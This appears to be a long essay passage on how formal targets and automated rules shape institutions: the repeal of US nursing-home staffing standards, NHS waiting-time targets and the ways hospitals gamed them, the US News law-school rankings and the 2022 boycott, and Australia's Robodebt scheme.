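The requirements never took effect. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that Republican states and industry groups sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes. Two federal courts struck down its main provisions in 2025, and that July Congress barred the agency from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. In December the agency repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care* (2025) restores the older standard, which requires a home of any size to have a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day.

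The agency's main practical argument was that the country has too few nurses, so rural and tribal homes might have closed instead of hiring more. That was a serious objection to a uniform national minimum, but a weaker reason for having no minimum anywhere. The Californian evidence suggests that a minimum can save lives where homes are able to meet it.

Some oversight remains. Homes must still assess how many staff their residents need, and the rule on reporting the share of Medicaid money spent on direct care also survived the repeal, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. Inspectors can still penalise homes for having too few staff, and News From The States' *Iowa nursing homes lead the nation in short-staffing violations* (2026) reports that they cited 66 homes in Iowa alone in fiscal 2026. In October 2026 CMS and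 the states announced $275 million to recruit and retain nurses in nursing homes, including up to $40,000 per nurse towards repaying student loans (CMS, 2026). The next month CMS proposed to relax other rules. One change would let buyers of older homes keep rooms for more than two residents, and *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms* (Gayed, 2026) recommends that investors take note of it.

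Nursing-home residents are already in the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone, because almost nobody needs their labour. Like the British pensioners of 1908, they are protected because voters and legislators chose to protect them, and that protection pays for most of their care. Explicit control has been much less effective at ensuring that the money buys good care. The owners could use explicit control too, and lawsuits and an Act of Congress stopped the staffing rule before it had protected anyone.

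## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

Since 1948 the National Health Service (NHS) has offered tax-funded care, mostly free to the patient, throughout the United Kingdom. Unlike the American nursing homes, its hospitals had no investors to pay, but they often kept patients waiting. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years for a planned operation. From 2000 the government in England forced waits down by publishing targets and threatening managers' jobs. Scotland and Wales did not adopt this policy, so researchers can estimate the targets' effects by comparing England with them.

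### Star ratings and managers' jobs

A patient who needs a planned operation sees a family doctor, then a hospital specialist, and then waits for admission. In the 1990s, Conservative governments tried to shorten that last wait by making hospitals compete for contracts, with modest results. Labour won the 1997 election partly on a promise to do better. In 2000 it announced a maximum wait of 18 months, to apply from March 2001, and said the limit would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

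The government also gave each NHS trust, a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other local services, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). For general hospitals, six of the nine key targets were about waiting (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009, *Naming and shaming*). Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and considered it a watered-down version of Soviet production planning.

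Targets for emergency care required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival, and from December 2004 this applied to 98 per cent of patients.

Scotland and Wales gained control of their own health services in 1999. Scotland kept an older guarantee of treatment within 12 months, but it exempted some patients and did not publish each hospital's waits or threaten managers over them. Wales at first abandoned its targets, then introduced so many (104 by 2003–04) that managers were unsure which ones mattered. People in the Welsh service also believed that failing trusts would get extra money.

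### How far waits fell

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares how waiting times changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. If the two services would otherwise have followed similar trends, the extra fall in England is the effect of the English regime. The share of patients on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by about 6 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, or a fifth of its starting level. The extra fall was about 35 per cent of the starting level for waits over nine months and about 60 per cent for waits over a year.

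Scotland's figures had to be adjusted before they could be compared with England's, because they left out some patients, such as those who had turned down a date or whose treatment doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 Scotland had almost 109,000 people waiting, but fewer than 79,000 after these exclusions. It met its guarantee by its own count but would have missed it under English rules. Official figures can therefore make a service look better than it is even where no manager's job depends on them.

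A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), examined whether the improvement had harmed other patients. Compared with Scotland, the average wait of patients who got treatment fell by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, fell by 55 days. Those with the shortest waits waited about a day longer than before. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned care. They did not admit fewer emergencies or send planned patients home sooner, and deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland.

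Deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 percentage points more in England, but heart attack patients don't come from waiting lists, so something other than these targets probably helped, and it might have shortened waits too. To deal with this kind of problem, Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. When the share of a hospital's listed patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted just under 1 per cent more patients over the next three months. That makes it much more likely that the targets themselves had an effect.

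Money helped. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* concludes that successful efforts usually combine several measures, including a larger supply of care. But Wales, which did not use such threats, increased funding per head about as fast as England. Besley and colleagues found that, compared with Wales, the English regime nearly eliminated waits of over a year in a typical trust and cut the number of people waiting between nine and 12 months by about two-thirds.

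They also found that English hospitals treated people close to the limit first, which left others waiting longer than they otherwise would have. This lengthened the average wait by up to a month in the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth. Propper and colleagues saw no clear reordering of the list when they compared England with Scotland, though their test for the most urgent patients failed because the two countries had already begun to diverge before the targets were introduced.

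### The forms of gaming

Bevan and Hood use "gaming" to mean behaviour that meets a target while defeating its purpose, or that neglects what the target leaves out. They looked in the NHS for three kinds of gaming already known from Soviet factories.

When planners base next year's target on this year's result, managers have a reason not to do too well. The evidence for this ratchet effect in the NHS is thin and comes mostly from cost targets in the 1990s. Targets can also lead units to do just enough to meet them. Ambulance trusts improved until they reached about 75 per cent of urgent calls within eight minutes, then stopped improving. There were strong allegations that some had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where a crew can reach more people in that time. Such moves would have left rural patients waiting longer.

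The third kind, distorted output, has the most evidence. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Accurately recorded response times tail off gradually, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also varied, from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

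Doctors in emergency departments reported that managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the four-hour clock did not run while patients waited there. Others met a separate limit on trolley waits by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey recalled doing so. Imprecise memory alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

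Hospitals could also manipulate their waiting lists. The National Audit Office, which checks central government spending, found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments were made by junior staff following a bad procedure, and others looked deliberate. A later check of 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals under more pressure suspended or removed more people from their lists, a statistical sign of the same thing. They thought this might have been better list-keeping, because deaths did not rise. But they measured deaths only among patients who reached hospital, and someone removed from a list may never have got there.

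The worst documented harm occurred without any false figures, when a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

It is impossible to say how common this gaming was, because nobody checked the data systematically and most of the evidence surfaced through unrelated inquiries and tip-offs. In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target. They suspected that central government was content not to look, since ministers wanted good figures as much as managers did. Beijing and China's provincial leaders had a similar shared interest in good figures in 1958, with far worse consequences.

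### A distortion that may have saved lives

The four-hour target also produced a spike in patients leaving emergency departments just before the deadline. Bevan and Hood counted this as gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to work out how the target affected patients.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used hospital records from 2011 to 2013 to estimate how waits would have been distributed without the deadline. They then compared the treatment and survival of the affected patients with what the rest of the distribution would predict. Doctors under the deadline ordered more tests and admitted more people, and many of these admissions seem to have been made to meet the deadline. Yet deaths within 30 days were 14 per cent lower among patients whose waits the target changed. The published version (2023) puts the time saved at 21 minutes and reports the same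 14 per cent reduction in deaths.

Deaths fell more in groups of patients whose waits were shortened more, rather than in groups with more extra admissions, so Gruber and colleagues attribute the fall to the shorter waits. Their method assumes that the patients whom staff hurried were not unusually healthy. They could test this only against recorded characteristics, such as age, and there are no systematic records of waits from before the target. A 14 per cent fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a 21-minute reduction in waits, and I would want a second study before relying on the exact figure.

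### Why rewarding speed can help or harm

Economists have a standard explanation for how one reward can have such different effects. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Earlier models treated pay for results mainly as a way to make people work harder, but Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that it also directs their attention. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may teach what the test covers and stop teaching curiosity and clear writing.

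Suppose a hospital has 10 hours to divide between speed (w) and care (c), and patients gain √w + √c, so each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before. An even split gives patients 2√5, about 4.47. If ministers reward speed so heavily that managers maximise 3√w + √c instead, managers will spend 9 hours on speed and 1 on care, and patients will get 3 + 1 = 4.

But the hospital may have started with one hour on speed and nine on care, which also gives patients 4. Managers would choose this split if they maximised √w + 3√c. If ministers add a reward worth 2√w, speed and care count equally, and managers divide the hours evenly. If ministers add 8√w instead, managers spend nine hours on speed and one on care, and patients are back at 4. So a reward for speed can correct neglect or cause it, depending on how strong it is and where the hospital started.

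In 2000 English hospitals were probably spending too little time on speed, since waits of over a year were common and almost everyone agreed that they were too long. If extra money also gives a hospital 12 hours instead of 10, spending nine on speed and three on care gives patients a benefit of about 4.73, more than the even split gave them before. Patients could therefore be better off overall even while managers were neglecting care, which makes the neglect harder to find by looking for worse results.

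Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model also includes the risk that workers bear when their pay depends on a noisy measure. They show that a fixed wage can be best even when some of the work can be measured well, because rewarding that part draws effort away from the rest. An employer can also give the easily measured work to one person and the rest to another, or restrict what workers may do instead of paying them for results. This analysis suggests a reason to employ officials as Weber described them, with a salary, fixed duties and no bonus.

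### Mid Staffordshire

The best-known failure of these years happened at the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital in Stafford. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the care it gave between 2005 and 2009. When he published the second report in February 2013, he said he had considered evidence from more than 250 witnesses and over a million pages of documents (Francis, 2013, *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*).

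Staff had left patients in soiled bedclothes, put water out of their reach and not helped those who could not feed themselves. In the emergency department, receptionists without medical training decided how urgently new arrivals needed care. Newspapers claimed that 400 to 1,200 people had died needlessly, but those figures came from comparing death rates, which cannot show that better care would have saved a particular patient.

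Francis concluded that the trust had put meeting waiting-time targets, balancing its books and seeking foundation status ahead of acceptable care. Foundation status gave trusts more independence from ministers but required sound finances. The trust had set out to save about £10 million in 2006–07, largely by cutting staff. The report's announcement on Wired-Gov also blames a system that put corporate self-interest and cost control ahead of patients.

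The targets caused some of the harm. Doctors left seriously ill patients to treat minor cases that were nearing the four-hour limit, and a nurse, Helene Donnelly, complained in 2007 that senior colleagues expected staff to falsify waiting times. But much of the worst neglect took place on ordinary wards, where the four-hour target no longer applied. Every English hospital had the same targets, and few failed so badly. The shortage of nurses, due in large part to pressure to save money, explains more directly why patients went unfed.

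The regional health authority and the Department of Health both examined the trust's bid for foundation status and missed the problem, and local committees detected no systemic failings. According to Patient Safety Learning, the truth came out partly because people finally took the trust's death rates seriously, but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Julie Bailey started the group after her mother died in the hospital in 2007.

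Death rates are also a formal measure, and the trust's death rate helped expose what other measures had hidden. It was useful partly because managers had been working to improve waiting times but not the death rate. The relatives had no power over the hospital through their work or their taxes. But they had seen the wards themselves, and they could go to newspapers, regulators and members of Parliament, who could order an inquiry.

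Staff can be as important as relatives. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia which found that inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip-off from an employee. They also describe a London trust, St George's, that twice reported its own poor transplant results and suspended the operations itself. They therefore recommend unannounced visits as well as better statistics. If machines took over much of the work on a ward, inspectors would have fewer employees to hear from. Complete and honest machine records might make up for some of that loss if the trust could not decide what went into them.

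### Thirty years of reform, and the return of league tables

Hospital targets were part of a longer effort to run British government more like a business. Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon assessed that effort in *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), using about 30 years of central government records, and concluded that government cost a bit more and worked a bit worse. They found that administration costs had risen by about 40 per cent in real terms, although the civil service had shrunk by a third, and that formal complaints and legal challenges had risen sharply.

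Some of those extra complaints may have come from a public more willing to complain, and no one can observe how Britain would have fared without the reforms. Total public spending also roughly doubled over the period, so departments had more to administer. Still, the reformers had promised large savings, and Hood and Dixon could not find them. Departments kept changing how they counted costs, which made it hard for Hood and Dixon to look for savings and for anyone in government to know whether the reforms were working.

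The star ratings ended in 2005, but the targets remained. Ministers lowered the four-hour standard from 98 to 95 per cent in 2010, and hospitals in England have not met it nationally since 2015. By 2019 the NHS had missed or deferred so many targets that The King's Fund (2019) advised it to stop setting ones it had no realistic hope of meeting. Threats had worked when funding was growing quickly and most people agreed on what needed fixing, but they could not make up for a shortage of beds and nurses.

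The government nevertheless returned to ranking trusts. In September 2025 NHS England, which then ran the service, published league tables of all the country's trusts and planned to update them every quarter. Its interim goals for March 2026, modest by the standards of 2004, were for 78 per cent of emergency patients to be dealt with within four hours and 65 per cent of planned patients to start treatment within 18 weeks. The tables cover patient safety and other measures as well as waiting times, and successful trusts can again earn more freedom. But a trust that runs a deficit cannot reach the top two of the four main groups, however good its care, so managers still have a strong reason to put balancing the budget first.

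## Rankings of American law schools

*U.S. News & World Report*, a commercial American magazine, has ranked law schools every year since 1990. By the 2000s many law schools were admitting students and awarding scholarships with the magazine's formula in mind, although the magazine cannot remove a dean, set a budget or withdraw a school's accreditation. In the English hospital system, by contrast, ministers could dismiss managers who missed their waiting-time targets.

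The magazine's influence comes from its readers. In Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), the legal writer David Lat recalls looking up the list about 30 years ago and choosing the highest-ranked school that had admitted him. Law partners and judges also consider rank when they hire. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder wrote that most educators resented the rankings but could not safely ignore their effect on applicants, alumni and employers.

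### Turning a school into a number

In the mid-2000s, 40 per cent of a school's overall score came from surveys that asked academics, lawyers and judges about its reputation. Another 25 per cent depended on how selective the school was, 20 per cent on how many graduates found jobs and passed the bar exam (the test for a licence to practise), and 15 per cent on resources such as spending per student. Selectivity mostly meant new students' median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), worth 12.5 per cent of the total score, and their median college grades, worth 10 per cent.

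Espeland and Sauder call this kind of process commensuration, which means turning different qualities into one number. The magazine put each quality on a common scale, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results. Like prices, the weights set how much of one thing could be exchanged for another. Grades had a weight of 10 and test scores a weight of 12.5, so a school whose grades fell by one standard deviation could make up the loss by raising its test scores by 0.8 of a standard deviation. Market prices at least come from bargaining between many buyers and sellers, but one publisher chose these weights.

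A single number helps applicants compare nearly 200 schools, but it hides differences between them. A school that teaches working adults in the evening appears on the same list as one that trains future professors, as if one were a worse version of the other. The formula also did not measure tuition or teaching quality.

### What the interviews showed

Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. Their earlier article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) explained how the ranking changed the schools it was meant to measure. Besides commensuration, it described the self-fulfilling prophecy, Merton's term for a belief that comes true because people act on it.

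Suppose two schools are almost equally good, and chance ranks one 48th and the other 55th. Strong applicants prefer the first, so its students' test scores rise the next year. Many of the academics surveyed about reputation know little about most schools, and some go by last year's rank. A university president may also give more money to a law school that is rising. After a few years, the first school is stronger by these measures. In data from 1996 to 2003, a school's rank affected both where applicants chose to go and whom the school admitted, which fits this account.

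A school cannot easily improve its reputation, but it can raise its students' test scores by offering scholarships to applicants who scored well. An article quoted by TaxProf Blog, a news site for law professors, reported that these "merit" scholarships had been exceptionally rare a generation earlier. By 2009, 38,000 of the country's 145,000 law students had one, at a total cost of more than $500 million. Because the formula used medians, a school had good reason to pay for an applicant who scored one point above its median, and much less reason to pay for one who scored a point below, however good a lawyer that person might become.

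Some schools improved only their figures. They moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its calculation until 2009, or gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs around the date when schools counted who was working. A few schools lied about their figures. In 2012 the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, fined the University of Illinois $250,000 for publishing false test scores and grades.

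Interviews are good evidence of how deans reasoned, but they cannot show how much the ranking changed the average school. *With Federal Loan Limits Looming, Law Schools Need a New Playbook*, an article from the legal education institute AccessLex, points out that merit awards have grown significantly more than need-based grants across American higher education, so the law school ranking cannot be the only cause of the shift toward merit aid. The interviews also don't show whether graduates became worse lawyers. They show most clearly that scholarship money moved away from students who needed it, for reasons that many of the people moving it disliked.

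### Why a dean who dislikes the ranking follows it

One dean compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation. Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al-Qaeda to Attack U.S. News* (2016) quotes Espeland and Sauder as saying that many deans justifiably feared losing their jobs over bad numbers. But even deans with secure jobs would have found the rankings hard to ignore.

In a hypothetical example, two similar schools have the same scholarship budget. Each dean can give the money to students who need it or use it to recruit students with high test scores. The table rates each outcome by how good each dean considers it, counting both their school's rank and what they think a law school is for. School A's number comes first.

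| | B gives aid by need | B buys test scores |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives aid by need** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A buys test scores** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by buying scores whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B gives aid by need, and 2 instead of 1 if B also buys scores. The same is true for B, so both schools buy scores and get 2 each, although both deans would prefer the 3 they would each get if both gave aid by need. Because rank is relative, neither school rises, and poorer students lose the money. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to pull institutions away from human interests even when the people in charge can see it happening.

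Real deans make this choice every year, which could help them cooperate. Suppose each of two schools gives aid by need until the other cheats by buying scores, then buys scores every year after. A school that cheats gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later year, so a dean who values a point next year at more than half a point this year would not cheat. But deans need to see what other schools are doing, which is hard with nearly 200 of them. An open agreement might also be illegal. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over a pact that included giving undergraduates aid only by need.

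The game also treats the schools as equals, but Yale can fill its classes with high scorers without paying them to come, so it loses little in rank by giving need-based aid. The table leaves out the students, some of whom gain from merit aid. It also leaves out the magazine, which can change every number in the table by changing its weights.

### The withdrawal of 2022

On 16 November 2022 Yale, which had ranked first since 1990, announced that it would stop sending data to U.S. News. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*, its dean, Gerken (2022), objected that median test scores and grades made up 20 per cent of a school's score. She argued that this pushed schools to spend millions of dollars on the students with the highest scores instead of those with the greatest need. Only Harvard and Yale, she said, still gave aid entirely by need. She also complained that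 the magazine effectively counted graduates on Yale's own public-interest fellowships as unemployed and ignored loan forgiveness when it measured student debt.

Harvard, Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford soon followed (IAALS, *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings*, 2022). TaxProf Blog's *With Penn and University of Washington, 13 Law Schools Are Not Participating* (2022) reports that ten of the traditional top 14 were among the first 13 schools to leave. After New York University joined them, only Chicago, Virginia and Cornell remained of the top 14, according to the National Association of Scholars' *Yale Parts the Rankings Sea*. More than 60 schools eventually withdrew.

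Cornell's dean, Jens David Ohlin, agreed that the ranking distorted schools' decisions but thought leaving would not have the effect people hoped for. In a statement reprinted by TaxProf Blog, he pointed out that the ABA already made schools publish most of the data the magazine used.

He was right about the data. In a letter to deans on 2 January 2023, reproduced in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023), the magazine said it would rank every school from public figures, whether or not the school cooperated. But by then it had talked to more than 100 deans and other representatives, and it made several concessions. It promised to give less weight to reputation and more to jobs and bar results, and to give full credit for long-term fellowships that schools paid for. It put off any measure of need-based aid or loan forgiveness, which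 it said would take more time.

The boycott failed as a way of withholding data, because the magazine had another source. The schools' criticism was more effective, since a ranking that most of the famous schools had denounced was harder to present as authoritative. *University rankings and their critics* (Hamann and Ringel, 2023) describes a mutual dependence in which rankings borrow prestige from elite universities, and those universities need good ranks to satisfy applicants and alumni. This mutual dependence was visible in April 2023, when the magazine delayed its new list because of an "unprecedented number of inquiries", some of them from schools that were supposedly boycotting it, according to headlines collected in TaxProf Blog's *The US News Law School Rankings* (2023).

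### What the new formula rewards

The New Republic's *Yale Law School's Revolt of the Elites* predicted that meeting Gerken's criticisms would raise Yale and its peers even higher. When the list came out in May 2023, little had changed at the top, although Stanford now shared first place with Yale. By April 2026, several of the schools that led the boycott had lost ground. Stanford was alone in first place, Yale shared second with Chicago, and Harvard was sixth. A school's reputation now counts for less in the ranking than it did. Berkeley was 16th and Georgetown joint 18th, though academics still rated them joint fifth and joint 11th, according to TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026).

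Small differences between schools can now have a large effect on their ranks. In the class of 2024, 98.4 per cent of Stanford's 199 graduates had long-term, full-time jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2 per cent of Yale's 215. About three Stanford graduates and eight Yale graduates had neither, and this gap helped decide first place. Ranks can also change faster than the schools themselves. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that, lower down, the University of Miami and the University of Louisville each climbed 22 places in a year.

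However, jobs and bar results, which applicants care about, now make up 58 per cent of the score. A school that had relied on its reputation has a reason to help its weaker students pass the bar exam and find work. A school can still raise its employment rate by paying its own graduates, but it gets full credit only if their positions are full-time and long-term, and such positions at least benefit the graduates.

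Rankings also help applicants who know no lawyers and would otherwise have to rely on reputation. In its letter to deans, the magazine took credit for making schools outside the Ivy League better known. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame who studies the ranking, told Bloomberg Government that it gives a rough sense of where schools stand, in tiers that generally match their employment results. These are good reasons to publish comparable data and perhaps to group schools into tiers, but much weaker reasons to rank one school ninth and another 13th.

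### Scholarships after the boycott

The ranking now gives much less weight to test scores and grades than to jobs and bar results. Yet scholarships seem to have changed very little. *Law Schools Ponder Strategies for the Changing Financial Aid Landscape* (Austin, 2025), an article for the organisation that runs the LSAT, reports that need-based aid at law schools is "nearly nonexistent". Gisele Joachim, a vice-president at the organisation, told Austin that this was largely because schools want to raise their average test scores and grades.

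According to the AccessLex article, deans still have a reason under the new formula to use merit aid to attract applicants with high test scores, because selective schools tend to have better employment and bar results. Aaron Taylor, who directs AccessLex's Center for Legal Education Excellence, calls this Robin Hood in reverse, because poorer students take out loans to pay fees that help fund discounts for richer classmates. Nearly half of accredited schools did not mention need-based grants on their websites, while 96 per cent mentioned merit aid.

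The boycott therefore reformed the ranking but did not end its influence over the schools. In the latest round, 157 of 198 schools answered the magazine's survey, so some that left have probably returned. In a poll by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58 per cent of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some prestige in the last couple of years, but this does not mean that schools ignore them.

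The strongest schools left first and had the least to lose. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* shows that New Hampshire and Southwestern, neither of them near the top, joined the boycott in December 2022, before the magazine had announced its new method. But Yale had already made leaving respectable, and a weaker school acting alone would have taken a bigger risk. When Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data for the undergraduate ranking in 1995, it dropped from the second quarter of the magazine's list to the bottom quarter.

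Schools also give up much less by refusing to fill in a survey than by ending merit scholarships. 7Sage's *Law School Scholarships and Financial Aid*, a guide from another test-preparation company, lists only Harvard, Yale and Stanford as basing aid solely on need. If that is right, almost every school that joined the boycott still gives scholarships for high test scores.

A change in federal loans may do more for poorer students than the boycott did. Students who start law school from July 2026 can no longer take out the federal loans that covered the full cost of attendance, and the remaining federal loan is capped at $50,000 a year. Iain Davis, an admissions dean at the University of Denver, told Austin that only seven accredited schools cost less than that. Students with little credit history may not be able to borrow the rest privately, so schools that depend on their tuition now have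 a financial reason to help them, and some are discussing moving merit money into need-based aid. These schools will first need a new way to identify poorer students, because the usual federal form ignores the income of law students' parents and so makes nearly everyone who comes straight from college look needy.

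## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

A law school dean who followed the rankings could still make an exception for an applicant. Australia's benefits agency largely gave up that discretion in 2016, when it let a computer program decide that people owed it money. The Dutch tax authority used a program to help choose which benefit claims to investigate, and officials then demanded back whole years of childcare benefit over small errors. Both governments later had to compensate the people they had pursued.

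### From caseworkers to system designers

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that police officers, welfare workers and other front-line staff make policy as much as legislators do, because their daily choices determine what people get. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes two reasons to value this discretion. Lipsky's reason is practical, since nobody can write instructions that cover every case. Better computers might weaken that reason, but they would not weaken the one given by the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that an office benefits from staff with different moral outlooks because some will question what others let pass.

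*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how some Dutch agencies lost most of this discretion. Officials in the student grants department once judged for themselves who was gifted and poor enough for a scholarship. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for his own education.

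Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials only pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Their approval was nominal, like the approval now in dispute in American medical insurance. In 1986 a new law replaced these officials with clerks who typed forms into the computer, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. When applicants enter their own data, the agency no longer needs the clerks and becomes a system-level bureaucracy, whose remaining staff design the software, manage the process or deal with questions and complaints.

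Speeding fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras and computers issued fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this. A program can't be influenced by seeing an applicant arrive by car, and they cited research that found decisions were legally sounder when officials used expert systems. But they argued that discretion had moved to the designers, who have to turn a statute into exact definitions and decision trees. The designers of the student grants system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone whose case the system handles, not just the people on one caseworker's caseload.

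### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them. The law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid someone over a longer period, often the whole year. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme that became known as Robodebt divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

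Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The system averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

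Income averaging works tolerably well for people with steady wages, but they seldom need benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher who examined the method for the official inquiry, points out that it was especially unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

### The removal of human checks

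The agency had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to review someone's file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide exact pay records.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how this changed. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the agency began acting on the averaged figure unless the person could disprove it. It asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss they had been on benefits.

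Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, because the planned savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the agency could expect to raise most debts by averaging, without hearing from the person. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

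After September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 notices a week, whereas its officers had once reviewed 20,000 files a year. Victorian-era poor law guardians had often evaded the ban on relief outside the workhouse, but the agency usually had no official handling a case who could have made an exception.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government took money from their current benefits and tax refunds, and used private debt collectors. The court's later judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), refers to many documented deaths connected to these debts.

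### The warnings

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation.

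The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. To change the law, the government would have had to tell Parliament that it wanted to alter, years afterwards, what people had been entitled to receive.

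Staff objected too. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, told the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". A minister in the next government recalled her words in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. The minister had a political interest in praising her, but the commission called for genuine consultation with front-line workers and better ways for them to report problems, which also suggests that managers had been ignoring them.

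By then newspapers were reporting many false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, had begun an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials also gave him the 2014 warning, but told him untruthfully that the scheme had since changed to address it. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report to rebut critics of the scheme.

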